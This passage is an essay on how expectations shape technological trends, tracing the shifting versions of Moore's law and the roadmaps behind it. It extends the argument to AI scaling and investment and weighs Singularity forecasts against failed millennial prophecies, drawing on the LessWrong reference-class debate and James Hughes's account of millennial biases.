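Many sociologists and historians of technology argue that people who believe in a technological trend help produce it, so extending the trend is different from predicting a physical process. The number of transistors on a chip grows only if companies build new factories, and companies build them when they expect to make a profit. The neutrons in Fermi's chain reaction, by contrast, would have multiplied at the same rate whatever physicists expected. A trend that depends on expectations can still be regular enough to plan around, like a train timetable, but it continues only while people work to keep it going and have the money to do so.

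A sociologist or historian can accept every data point on Kurzweil's graphs of computing power and still disagree with him about the cause. Kurzweil thinks the growth follows from a law of technological evolution, while the scholars discussed here look for the promises, budgets and rivalries that kept it going.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology*, an early work in the sociology of expectations, that people turn promises into requirements. One of his cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. Japanese engineers promised sharper pictures, and European governments and manufacturers decided they needed a system of their own. They spent heavily on one before digital television made it obsolete.

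Van Lente developed the argument with Arie Rip, another Dutch scholar of science and technology. The process usually starts with a loose promise that a technology could do something valuable. As more people repeat the promise, they begin to expect the field to achieve it, and a government or company that ignores it seems to be falling behind, so the promise becomes a requirement. Funders set up a program with a budget and milestones, and researchers turn the promise into specific tasks. When they reach a milestone, supporters cite it as proof that the promise was sound and ask for money for the next round.

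In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) treat expectations as performative, which means that stating them changes what people do. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, had pointed out that this matters most before a technology reaches the market, when its usefulness is unproven and someone has to keep investing. Joly and Le Renard (2021), writing about genetics and nuclear energy, add that promises coordinate people, because once many of them expect the same future, each can make plans that depend on the others.

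Reaching a milestone is weaker confirmation than a program's supporters tend to think. It shows that the technology can do what the milestone required, but the managers may have chosen that milestone because they thought they could reach it, and the neglected alternatives did not get the same funding. Still, none of this makes a promise false, since every railway bridge also began as a promise used to raise money, and most of them carry trains.

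### Four versions of Moore's law

Moore's law is the best test case, because the trend was unusually steady and Gordon Moore worked in the industry he was forecasting. In 1965 he was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, a California chipmaker, and was interested in the cheapest way to make electronic components. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon but raises the chance that a flaw will ruin the chip, so there is a number per chip at which each component costs least. Moore found that this number had been doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

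Moore's graph had only five points. Mollick (2006), who interviewed Moore for a history of Moore's law, reports that the last point represented a product Fairchild had not yet released. Moore told him that working inside the industry put him "a year or two" ahead of most people. Some of the forecast's accuracy therefore came from inside information.

In 1975 Moore announced that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by about 1980. He expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to fill almost all the available space, leaving designers little to gain from cleverer layouts. But the new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. The doubling time did lengthen to two years, but almost immediately rather than around 1980.

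Other people then changed what the law was about. Over ten years, the versions give very different results:

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore, 1965 | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1,024 times |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years | 32 times |
| Popular press, 1990s | Chip performance | 18 months | About 100 times |
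| Mollick's measurement, late 1970s to mid-1990s | Memory transistors per square millimeter | 26 months | About 25 times |

None of the writers Mollick spoke to could trace the popular eighteen-month figure to its source. He concludes that Moore's law was several laws that replaced one another, and that people remembered them as a single accurate prediction.

The early record was also less regular than it looked. Moore's 1975 graph had no points for 1965 to 1968, and he later explained that it was hard to find chips from those years that came close to the possible limit. Leaving them out was reasonable because he wanted to show the best that manufacturers could do. But when his business partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in *Science* in 1977, he labeled it simply as circuit complexity over time, and readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. According to Mollick, the missing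 chips would have fallen below the line.

Lanier's suspicion that Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves is therefore reasonable in general, since something similar happened to Moore's law without anyone meaning to deceive. But this doesn't show that Kurzweil's graph is wrong. He measured the speed that $1,000 would buy, so changes in the definition of Moore's law don't affect his figures. Even the slowest version in the table shows very fast growth.

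### From forecast to target

Moore said of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a study of his years at Fairchild and Intel, argues that he designed Moore's law as a tool for driving innovation, selling microchips and beating other companies. The Computer History Museum reports that his 1965 article began as an internal paper meant to persuade Fairchild's customers to use its most advanced technology. The accounts differ about how much Moore intended, but he could have used the forecast to sell chips before other companies began planning around it.

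Intel couldn't keep up the pace alone, because it relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and helped to establish national and international roadmaps, which listed what each future generation of chips would need, such as how narrow the lines on the silicon had to be. Red entries in the international roadmap marked requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing. These entries are a clear example of what van Lente describes, a promise that has become a requirement.

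A simple calculation shows why a shared schedule helps. Suppose a new generation of chips needs ten suppliers, and each has an 80 percent chance of being ready on time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are ready is only 11 percent. If a roadmap gives every supplier a target and raises each one's chance to 98 percent, the chance that all ten are ready rises to 82 percent.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this kind of pattern as a self-fulfilling prophecy in his 1996 book *Knowing Machines*. In his account, technologists who expect steady improvement work to produce it and judge their work against it, so the improvement continues partly because they expected it to. MacKenzie also complained, in a passage Mollick quotes, that economists and sociologists had treated the Moore's law pattern as natural and hardly studied its causes.

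Mollick's explanation relies more on competition. In the late 1970s, the Japanese government paid a quarter of a billion dollars toward a joint research program by five electronics companies. Most American manufacturers were then trying to get ahead by using techniques meant for the next generation of memory chips in the current 64-kilobit generation, but their chips came out late. The Japanese companies improved older designs and beat most of the Americans to market by almost two years. By 1983, the Japanese companies controlled three quarters of the world market for this type of memory. Before they arrived, a delay at a few American companies could have held up a whole generation of chips. Afterward, a company lost its customers if it fell behind or held back its product to attempt too big a leap.

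This mechanism doesn't need much faith, because even a manager who privately thought the pace absurd had to match it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* compares the law to the laws of supply and demand, which depend partly on scarcity, partly on what masses of people want, and partly on what powerful institutions announce. This comparison fits Moore's law better than comparing it to a law of physics or a creed.

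Moore's law also shaped research outside the chip companies, as the historian Cyrus Mody describes in his book *The Long Arm of Moore's Law*. Grantome's *Scholars Award*, a summary of the research grant for the project, lists three effects on American science. Some researchers focused on radical alternatives to silicon, such as superconducting computers. Universities and other bodies set up institutions for making very small devices, and researchers in fields such as molecular biology adapted the chipmakers' techniques.

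The search for alternatives to silicon complicates the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. People funded it partly because they feared that silicon would stop improving, so the expectation of limits attracted money too, but silicon didn't reach those limits when expected. IBM spent years on superconducting computers and dropped most of the work in 1983, when silicon was still getting better.

### Ceruzzi's case for determinism

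Some historians think Moore's law is evidence for technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. Most historians of technology reject this belief and hold that people could have built different machines if politics or business had gone differently. *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (Ceruzzi, 2005) takes the regularity of the curve as evidence that the determinists have a point. The IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor* admits that historians find the law "unnerving" for this reason. If politics shapes technology, decades of political change should have made the curve less regular.

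The objection is a good one, but regularity can't settle the matter, because a roadmap can also produce a regular trend. A room may stay at 20 degrees because it is deep underground or because it has a thermostat. A roadmap works like the thermostat in that when the industry falls behind schedule, companies put more money and people into catching up, which removes the bumps Ceruzzi would expect to see.

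Belief in Moore's law didn't start the growth in computing, because the growth came first. According to *Moore's Regula*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of technology, Moore observed that the best number of components per chip had doubled about every year since 1959. Nobody could have been working to Moore's law before he made that observation, and by his own account few people were planning around it in 1975. Kurzweil's figures for computing per dollar go back even further, to mechanical calculators. A more general hope of better machines may still have helped attract funding for the growth.

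The growth described by Moore's law was uneven at first. It fell below the trend line in the late 1960s, and the early versions of the law lasted only a few years each. The pace became steady after the industry had settled on a few products and international competition had begun, and it stayed steady for about two decades. Belief and competition therefore explain the regularity of the curve, which Ceruzzi uses as evidence, better than they explain the growth itself.

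Expectations can fail when they meet a physical obstacle, as they did with charge-coupled memory. Two trends in the same chips show this more clearly. *Economics after Moore's Law* describes how transistors became more than 30 times smaller between Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 and its Pentium 4 in 2000. Each smaller transistor also ran faster and used less power, a regularity engineers call Dennard scaling. Around 2005 this scaling broke down because engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size, and chips would have overheated at higher speeds. Clock speeds nearly stopped rising, while the number of transistors kept growing. Physics, unlike belief, can explain why the same companies, with the same customers and the same wish for faster chips, could continue one trend but not the other.

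People have also been too pessimistic about what physics would allow. In the late 1970s, chipmakers expected that using light to print circuits on silicon would stop being practical by the mid-1980s, and some spent heavily on replacements. But engineers kept improving the old method, and it lasted for decades.

The Hoover Institution published a test based on what happens once transistors can't get any smaller. If determinists are right, it says, people can only wait for a new source of technological change. If incentives matter, innovation will continue in other forms. The test separates incentives from a rather passive kind of determinism, but not from Kurzweil's view, since he also expects people to find new methods when the old ones run out.

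The historian Thomas Misa (2019) looks for a middle ground. He divides history into eras whose economic and political structures encourage some technologies and discourage others, and he places Moore's law in the years 1975 to 2005. If he is right, the trend was real but depended on conditions that can end. A forecaster would then need to know both the slope of the line and whether those conditions still hold.

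### Engineers who forecast and build

In *The Visioneers* (2012), the historian Patrick McCray uses the word "visioneer" for people who did calculations and built organizations as well as describing a marvelous future. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, designed space colonies in the 1970s for thousands of inhabitants. He and his collaborators also built prototypes of an electromagnetic launcher for throwing material off the moon. Eric Drexler, who had worked with O'Neill as a student, became the best-known promoter of nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule.

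This makes them hard to classify as either prophets or ordinary engineers. Unlike a prophet, O'Neill could test part of his vision in a laboratory. But a working launcher prototype is little evidence that anyone will pay for a city in space, and nobody has built such a city.

Drexler's case is a warning against citing a research program as confirmation of the promise behind it. From 2000 the American government spent heavily on nanotechnology, but most of the money went to materials, chemistry and electronics rather than to the assemblers he had proposed. The word "nanotechnology" was so broad that promoters could make it sound revolutionary when describing benefits and ordinary when asked about risks. A program can therefore grow, produce useful results and keep the name of the original promise without making that promise any more likely to come true.

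Planners with a great deal of money have also extended curves that later flattened. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kevin Kelly describes how the US Air Force plotted the progress of aircraft in the early 1950s to help decide what to fund, since a new type of plane took decades to design and deliver. The Air Force could pay for whatever the curve suggested, which made conditions ideal for a self-fulfilling prophecy, and planes did get much faster for a while. But no piloted jet has beaten the record that an American SR-71 spy plane set in 1976. Flying faster generated more heat, used more fuel and cost more, and few jobs required it.

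### AI spending as an expectation

Much of this applies to the AI industry, where companies raise money by describing what future models will do. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen. They write that even if technology doesn't drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

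Researchers have found that a language model's errors fall in a regular way as engineers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These regularities, called scaling laws, are AI's counterpart to Moore's law. Only part of the resulting progress is self-fulfilling. Suppose a model's error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times as much computing then cuts the error by about 11 percent. Investors' confidence affects how many of these tenfold increases a company can afford. It can't change the 11 percent, though researchers may find a method that does better.

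A chart of AI progress by calendar year reflects both the scaling law and investors' decisions. The scaling law relates the amount of computing used to the performance it produces, and investors decide how much computing to fund each year. If they lost confidence, the chart would flatten even though the scaling law still held. AI companies would then have fewer good results to show investors, which would make it harder to raise money again.

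Spending also has a limit, however strongly investors believe in the trend. A company that spends $1 billion on training a model and triples the amount every year would be spending $59 trillion ten years later, around half of what the world now produces annually. Cheaper chips and better methods can keep progress going after spending slows, but anyone who extends a trend that investors have funded has to explain where the next decade's money will come from.

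Like Moore, the head of an AI company has inside information. They have seen models that the public hasn't, so their forecast for the next year deserves more attention than an outsider's. That doesn't mean they know much about 2045, and people who are raising money have a reason to sound confident about both.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly not about technology. They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and the rest "skeptics", and divide each camp into strong and weak. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, treat the outcome as inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, treat it as likely. Weak skeptics also make long-term forecasts but expect growth to level off.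 Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully make such forecasts, or that shorter ones deserve priority. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

In Fisher and Severini's view, the camps differ over three questions that science can't settle:

- Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they recognize it?
- How much of the past should a forecaster use, and how far ahead can anyone see?
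- Will innovations outpace the obstacles to further innovation, keep level with them or fall behind?

They think that anyone who expects artificial general intelligence soon needs favorable answers to all three, and that anyone who calls it inevitable must also be certain of those answers. They describe this as closer to "a sort of faith in technology" than to science.

Long before Silicon Valley's forecasters, the American historian Henry Adams worked out a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Neither coal companies nor historians were following a roadmap to make this happen, so his forecast is a nearly pure case of extending a line.

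Fisher and Severini also criticize the skeptics' curves. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who supplied some of Kurzweil's data and became one of his main opponents, believes growth under competition follows S-curves. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off near 72 percent. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92 percent of Americans were online. Modis had said his figure was only notional, but the error shows that choosing a curve with a ceiling also involves an assumption.

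In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided Kurzweil's trend lines and relied on surveys of AI experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that the trend lines had influenced the experts' opinions. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run, and only 31 percent of the people invited to the more recent survey replied. These figures are good reasons to doubt that the sample was representative, but they don't show where the respondents got their opinions. An expert who had read Kurzweil might still have had better reasons for a forecast than his trend lines.

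The three questions are less separate from evidence than Fisher and Severini suggest. Their own answer to the third relies partly on measurements. They cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so keeping up the same pace of discovery takes twice as many researchers over that period. Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That measurement could have come out differently, and it strongly supports the sociologists because the line stayed straight only while companies kept adding researchers.

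Transformationalists don't need all of the assumptions either. Machines could reach human ability through steady, linear progress, as in the simplest of Sandberg's models. If software can do most people's jobs, society will change a great deal whether or not the software counts as intelligent. The charge of faith is fair against people who call the singularity inevitable, but much weaker against those who give a probability and explain it.

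Fisher and Severini's best argument is that general AI might arrive largely because enough powerful people have decided it will. If governments and companies think somebody is bound to build it, each wants to be first, which is the competition Vinge described in 1993. Fisher and Severini hope that people who see how uncertain the forecast is will feel freer to choose another course. That could happen, but uncertainty may not end the race. A government that gives general AI only a 20 percent chance may still spend a great deal to avoid being second.

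### Waiting for the end and paying for it

Hal Lindsey's readers were waiting for God to act and had no way to bring the Rapture forward, but a company that predicts more capable machines can hire engineers and buy chips to build them. Its prediction may come true partly because the company made it, so comparing it with a prophecy that nobody could act on will tend to understate its chances.

The contrast is less sharp for believers who expect to bring about the predicted change themselves. Annie Besant's campaigners could help achieve Indian self-government, though apparently not the New Civilization.

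Forecasts about the Singularity should be divided in the same way. Money can buy more computing, and it has paid for more capable programs. Whether it can also produce an intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement brings smaller gains than the last. More money would not answer Proudfoot's objection to uploading.

Heavy spending is also poor evidence that a forecast is true. When ten companies invest because each has seen the other nine do it, they may all be relying on the same reason. An outsider who counts them as ten independent experts will be far too confident. The Facebook group Singularity 2045 was probably wrong to think that its members could hasten the event by spreading the word. But investors who believe the same message can fund a data center, and engineers then have to find out what its machines can do.

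## Whether resemblance to failed prophecies counts against a forecast

Critics treat the Singularity's resemblance to ancient apocalypses as evidence against the forecast, and those who call it "the rapture of the nerds" usually mean that it won't happen. Many proponents take the comparison as an insult, but a proponent can accept all the parallels Geraci found and still question their relevance to computers.

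### Origins and track records

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, so the dream makes no difference. Similarly, proof that Kurzweil took his six epochs from Teilhard de Chardin would not affect the accuracy of his figures for the price of computing.

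A claim's origin does matter when the claim has no other support. If a preacher got the date of a prophecy from a dream, anyone who learns this loses their only reason to expect something on that day, though the dream doesn't show that nothing will happen.

Critics have a better argument that doesn't mention origins. Many people have announced that a new world was about to begin, all of them have been wrong so far, and the next announcement therefore deserves doubt. This is ordinary reasoning from experience, and the list of failures is long:

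| Who | What they expected | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followers of the American preacher William Miller | Christ's return | October 1844 |
| Hal Lindsey | The last events before Christ's return | By about 1988 |
| Christian and secular survivalists | Social collapse after computers misread the year | January 1, 2000 |
| The radio preacher Harold Camping | Judgment Day, then the end of the world | May 21 and October 2011 |
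| Henry Adams | Human thought accelerating to infinity | By 2025 |

Camping's date for the Rapture led several writers to compare it with the Singularity. The day before that date, First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011) contrasted the jokes about Camping with the respectful coverage of the Singularity in *Time* and *The New York Times*. *Irrational Certainty* (2011), published on the day itself by Singularity Weblog, a blog for Singularity enthusiasts, also discussed the comparison.

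A list of failed predictions doesn't show how often predictions fail, because it leaves out all the others. To calculate a success rate, a critic has to specify which forecasts belong in the same group and count all of them.

### The LessWrong debate

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar to the present one. Psychologists have good evidence that using one can give more accurate predictions than detailed planning. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished that one day before the deadline too. People who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who simply named a day expected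 to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In forecasting, the outside view means going by past results and ignoring the details of the present case, and the inside view means reasoning from those details.

Robin Hanson proposed taking the outside view on AI as early as 2005, on a transhumanist mailing list. He suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events, counting how many of the events happened and how long they took, and then adjusting for other features of the predictions. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that nobody had a ready-made catalogue of such predictions. Whoever compiled one would have to decide what counted, and would tend to remember the cases that suited their thesis. He also asked why one should not instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in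 N.

In 2010 a LessWrong user called taw used the outside view to criticize some of the forum's favorite ideas. taw put the Singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which taw said was huge and had a success rate of zero. taw also invited readers to find a convincing class in which superhuman AI was likely, but doubted that they would succeed.

Readers found several such classes. One reader suggested enormous changes in society, which would include the Industrial Revolution. Another suggested things that science was never supposed to achieve, such as flying machines. Yudkowsky rejected the exercise as "reference class tennis". He thought the outside view worked for Christmas shopping because a person has a dozen earlier cases that are much alike. For a forecast twenty years ahead, he argued, there are a hundred possible classes, and choosing one already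 assumes the conclusion. A commenter made the same point with a parody that put taw's skepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which also had a success rate of zero.

That last figure isn't fair, since "much the same as before" is usually a good forecast over a few years. One participant pointed out that people had repeatedly expected shortages of coal, food or oil to end economic growth. Anyone who had ignored their arguments and looked only at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected growth of 2 or 3 percent a year. Yudkowsky countered with nuclear weapons, powered flight, the moon landing and the internet. The two sets of examples don't really conflict, because total growth can follow a long trend even as inventions arrive that nobody expected.

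Yudkowsky's full reply dealt with Hanson as well as taw. Hanson's reference class was the few times growth had suddenly sped up. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy took 58 years to double at first and now takes about 15. Hanson inferred from these jumps that the next kind of growth might double the economy every week or two. So taw and Hanson both used the outside view, but taw concluded that a new world almost never comes, while Hanson concluded that the next one might bring growth hundreds of times faster than today's.

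Yudkowsky added that people could pick the right reference class only afterwards. If a single AI improved itself explosively, they would compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, as Hanson expected, they would compare that to the invention of farming. If nothing happened, they would compare the forecast to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. He preferred to reason from causes and make weak, vague predictions.

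Hanson defended himself in the comments, saying he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He thought inside and outside views differ only in degree. Outside views rely on surface features that people already know to be useful, while inside views use hidden features and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to look at how earlier thinkers had fared when they reasoned with abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

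Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same problem when they discussed whether contact with aliens would be safe. Hanson thought past contacts were the obvious cases to look at. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead extrapolate from a trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology improves, and predict super-peaceful aliens.

Yudkowsky was right that taw's zero depends on a choice nobody had defended. But Hanson's request was also reasonable, and Yudkowsky's preferred alternative makes it hard to satisfy, because someone who makes only weak, vague predictions never builds a track record that others can check.

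### The arithmetic of resemblance

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a person thinks a forecast of great change has a 30 percent chance of being true, then notices that it looks millennial. Suppose also that 90 percent of false forecasts of great change look millennial, and 60 percent of true ones do. Out of 1,000 such forecasts, 300 are true and 180 of those look millennial, while 700 are false and 630 of those look millennial. So 180 of the 810 millennial-looking forecasts are true, which lowers the chance that this one is true from 30 percent to about 22 percent.

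So the resemblance counts against the forecast, but not by much. Its weight depends on how much more common it is among false forecasts than among true ones. If 90 percent of true forecasts looked millennial as well, the resemblance would not change the estimate. If only 9 percent did, the estimate would fall from 30 percent to about 4. If the person started at 30 percent because so many forecasts of a new world have failed, they have already made some of this correction, and making it again in full would count the same evidence twice.

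taw's argument leads to a much lower figure. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, gave a rule for estimating the chance of success on the next trial after *s* successes in *n* trials:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in 200 cases, the rule gives a probability of 1/202, or about 0.5 percent. It never gives zero, because a run of failures can't prove that success is impossible.

The gap between 22 percent and 0.5 percent comes from different assumptions. The first calculation treats the resemblance as one clue among others. Laplace's rule treats all 200 failures as trials of the same process and ignores everything else known about the new case. It also assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful. Miller, Lindsey and Camping all worked out their timetables from the Bible, so they may all have failed because of the same mistake. If the 200 cases contained only 20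 independent ones, the rule would give 4.5 percent.

A person can also be unsure whether the past cases are comparable at all. Suppose they would accept 0.5 percent if the cases are comparable and keep their 30 percent if they aren't:

| Confidence that the 200 cases are comparable | Resulting chance that the forecast is true |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 27% |
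| 0% | 30% |

Two people who agree about every failed prophecy in history can therefore end up far apart.

### Which past cases are comparable

Yudkowsky considers a reference class usable if the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, and if similar forces are at work in all of them. Millennialism meets the first condition better than he might like, because its past cases vary widely. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) gives examples ranging from medieval French peasants who left their fields to follow would-be prophets to the followers of Chairman Mao. A forecast about machines differs from these movements hardly more than Mao's differs from William Miller's.

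But the class fails the second part. Miller expected God to act, Mao had an army, and Kurzweil relies on chip designers. These three don't seem to have a process in common, so there is no shared success rate to measure.

Proponents can't set their forecast apart from failed prophecies just by calling it scientific, since Marxists called theirs scientific too. Marxism is probably the closest precedent for Kurzweil's version of the Singularity. Marxists claimed to have found a law of history, predicted abundance through technology, and expected people to bring it about. They transformed several countries but produced nothing like the society they had promised.

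In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), James Hughes gives some evidence that a movement's methods affect its success. Hughes is a transhumanist who founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Nick Bostrom. He reports that movements for a new society did best when they pursued worldly goals by human means. The Ghost Dance of the Sioux relied on supernatural help and ended in disaster, while the American civil rights movement, in which he also finds millennial hopes, won major reforms. Some of these movements therefore succeeded, but only in reforming their societies.

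Some older technological forecasts have the same mixed record. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, recalls that Francis Bacon imagined scientists working to conquer disease and prolong life, and that the Marquis de Condorcet expected people eventually to conquer death as well. Life expectancy in France has more than doubled since Condorcet's book was published in 1795, but people still die. His forecast fails as a single claim, but its more modest part, that people would live longer, has largely come true. A critic could also score the Singularity in parts, judging machine intelligence separately from raising the dead.

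The Industrial Revolution, often cited in reply to taw, is weaker evidence than it seems, because taw's class consisted of predictions and hardly anyone in 1700 predicted steam-powered factories. The example shows that the world is sometimes transformed, but not that anyone can predict it.

### Hughes's middle position

Hughes treats the resemblance as a warning that certain biases may be at work, not as a refutation. He says he isn't assessing the evidence for exponential change.

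He begins with three positions from Christian theology and looks for each of them elsewhere:

- Premillennialists, who wait for a redeemer, usually think that people can't affect the timing. Hughes finds a secular version in classical Marxism, where capitalism destroys itself and revolutionaries only have to explain this to the workers.
- Postmillennialists, who expect people to do the building, include Christians who campaigned against slavery, and Leninists, who thought the workers needed a revolutionary party to lead them.
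- Amillennialists believe that the millennium has already begun in some existing institution or movement. The Catholic Church took this view of itself. So did the Oneida Community, a nineteenth-century commune in New York State, whose founder taught that Christ had returned in the year 70 and that believers should therefore give up monogamy and private property. Communists abroad who thought Stalin's Soviet Union was a paradise are his secular case.

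Any of these beliefs can be hopeful or gloomy, and any of them can attach itself to a particular leader. From this Hughes derives four biases, and across his two works he finds an example of each in writing about new technology:

| Bias | The error | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utopian optimism | Underestimating risks | Kurzweil, who admits the dangers but stays enthusiastic |
| Apocalyptic pessimism | Overestimating risks | Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 called for a halt to research on robotics, genetics and nanotechnology |
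| Fatalism | Believing that nothing people do can change the outcome | Writers who doubt that wars, bans or energy crises could slow technology down |
| Messianism | Believing that one person, group or project has a unique part to play | Yudkowsky's institute, which hoped to build a friendly superintelligence to protect everyone |

A related error is the belief that a chosen group will be saved. Moravec warned that people who "dally too long on slow Earth" might be eaten by more advanced beings, and Hughes compares this to the damnation of unbelievers. He thinks most Singularity believers quietly expect to be among the lucky ones who merge with the machines. He also warns that people who divide the world into friends and enemies of a coming salvation can become violent, and the stakes they imagine make violence easy to justify.

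A belief can be hard to classify as premillennial or postmillennial. Crockford suggests that hopes for AI could be a form of postmillennialism, because people create the golden age themselves. Hughes stresses that Singularity writers often describe technology as advancing regardless of what people do, which is closer to premillennial fatalism. Both descriptions fit Kurzweil, who says engineers do the work but attributes the result to evolution.

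Hughes recognizes that a reaction can resemble one of the biases he describes and still be correct. For example, fear of the apocalypse was entirely reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis. Some individuals do change history, and nobody could do anything about a gamma-ray burst from colliding stars. He therefore recommends a kind of therapy in which forecasters ask themselves whether they are ignoring other explanations. He says in his abstract that this can separate grounded assessments of risk from their "psycho-cultural baggage".

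One of his examples shows the harm this baggage can do. In 2005 Kurzweil and Joy condemned scientists for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they saw as a recipe for terrorists. They also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses against new viruses. A year later, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine against that strain. This suggests that keeping the genome secret could have held back the kind of defenses they called for, though one vaccine doesn't prove that publication was safe.

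The millennium bug is his example of apocalyptic fear that did some good. Older programs stored years as two digits, so engineers worried that computers would read 2000 as 1900, causing power plants and air traffic control to fail. Some Christians saw this as a sign of the end times, and survivalists bought generators and guns. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and January 1, 2000 passed without major disruption.

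If the repairs prevented a disaster, the warning was sound, and critics are wrong to count it as a failed prophecy. But a prophet could say the same about any disaster that doesn't happen. Comparing organizations that made the repairs with similar ones that didn't can distinguish the two cases. Hughes concedes that people still dispute how necessary the spending on repairs was.

Psychologists have since found some support for his claim about fatalism. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, reports on research linking beliefs about the end of the world to reactions to threats such as climate change and AI. People who believed that divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures, according to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. This is a correlation among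 the general public, and it may not hold for people who expect machines to bring the end, since someone might be able to switch a machine off.

Hughes's therapy is useful for planning but does little to improve the forecast itself. He observes that Kurzweil and Joy made the same assumptions about which technologies were coming and when, and differed only over whether the result would be wonderful or terrible. Correcting Kurzweil's optimism and Joy's pessimism would leave those assumptions unchanged. Hughes also doesn't say how large a correction should be, so someone who discovers they are a utopian optimist still doesn't know whether to add five or fifty years to their predicted date.

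He isn't neutral either. By 2012 he was on the left of the transhumanist movement, and by his own account libertarians and Singularity believers had taken over its leading organization. All four biases he lists lead people to undervalue political action, which he wanted transhumanists to take up. His diagnosis may still be right, but a libertarian could draw up a similar list of biases for people who expect too much from governments.

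### Believers who reject the comparison

Many people who expect a Singularity deny that the comparison with failed prophecies is any evidence against it. Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* calls the Singularity "an ideology based wholly on logic and rationality" and treats religious descriptions of it as a smear. That description claims far too much, because the feelings about death that Kurzweil describes are not logic and give no reason to expect a Singularity.

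The blogger Steven Kaas rejected the comparison with the Rapture in a post titled "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". A fuller denial was on Wikipedia in 2012, and Hughes presumed that a believer had written it. According to that passage, the Rapture and the Singularity both involve transcendence, but people cause the Singularity by natural means, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what they do, insiders get no privileges, nobody takes revenge on unbelievers, and the belief rests on evidence.

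Some items on this list are stronger than others. Natural causes and human control are real differences, and they bear directly on whether failed prophecies are comparable cases. The outcome is uncertain in Vinge's version but much less so in Kurzweil's. The absence of privileges is doubtful if Hughes is right about who expects to merge with the machines. Whether the belief rests on evidence is in dispute, so listing it as a difference can't persuade anyone who doubts it.

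### Believers who accept it

Religious transhumanists tend to welcome the comparison. In 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association published its own list of parallels between the Millennium and the Singularity. In both, dramatic change is near although critics scoff, bodies and minds are transformed, life is extended indefinitely, and human work helps bring this about. Religious believers are a minority among transhumanists. Hughes reports a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which about two thirds of members were atheists, agnostics or otherwise nonreligious, and more than nine in ten expected progress to come from people rather than God.

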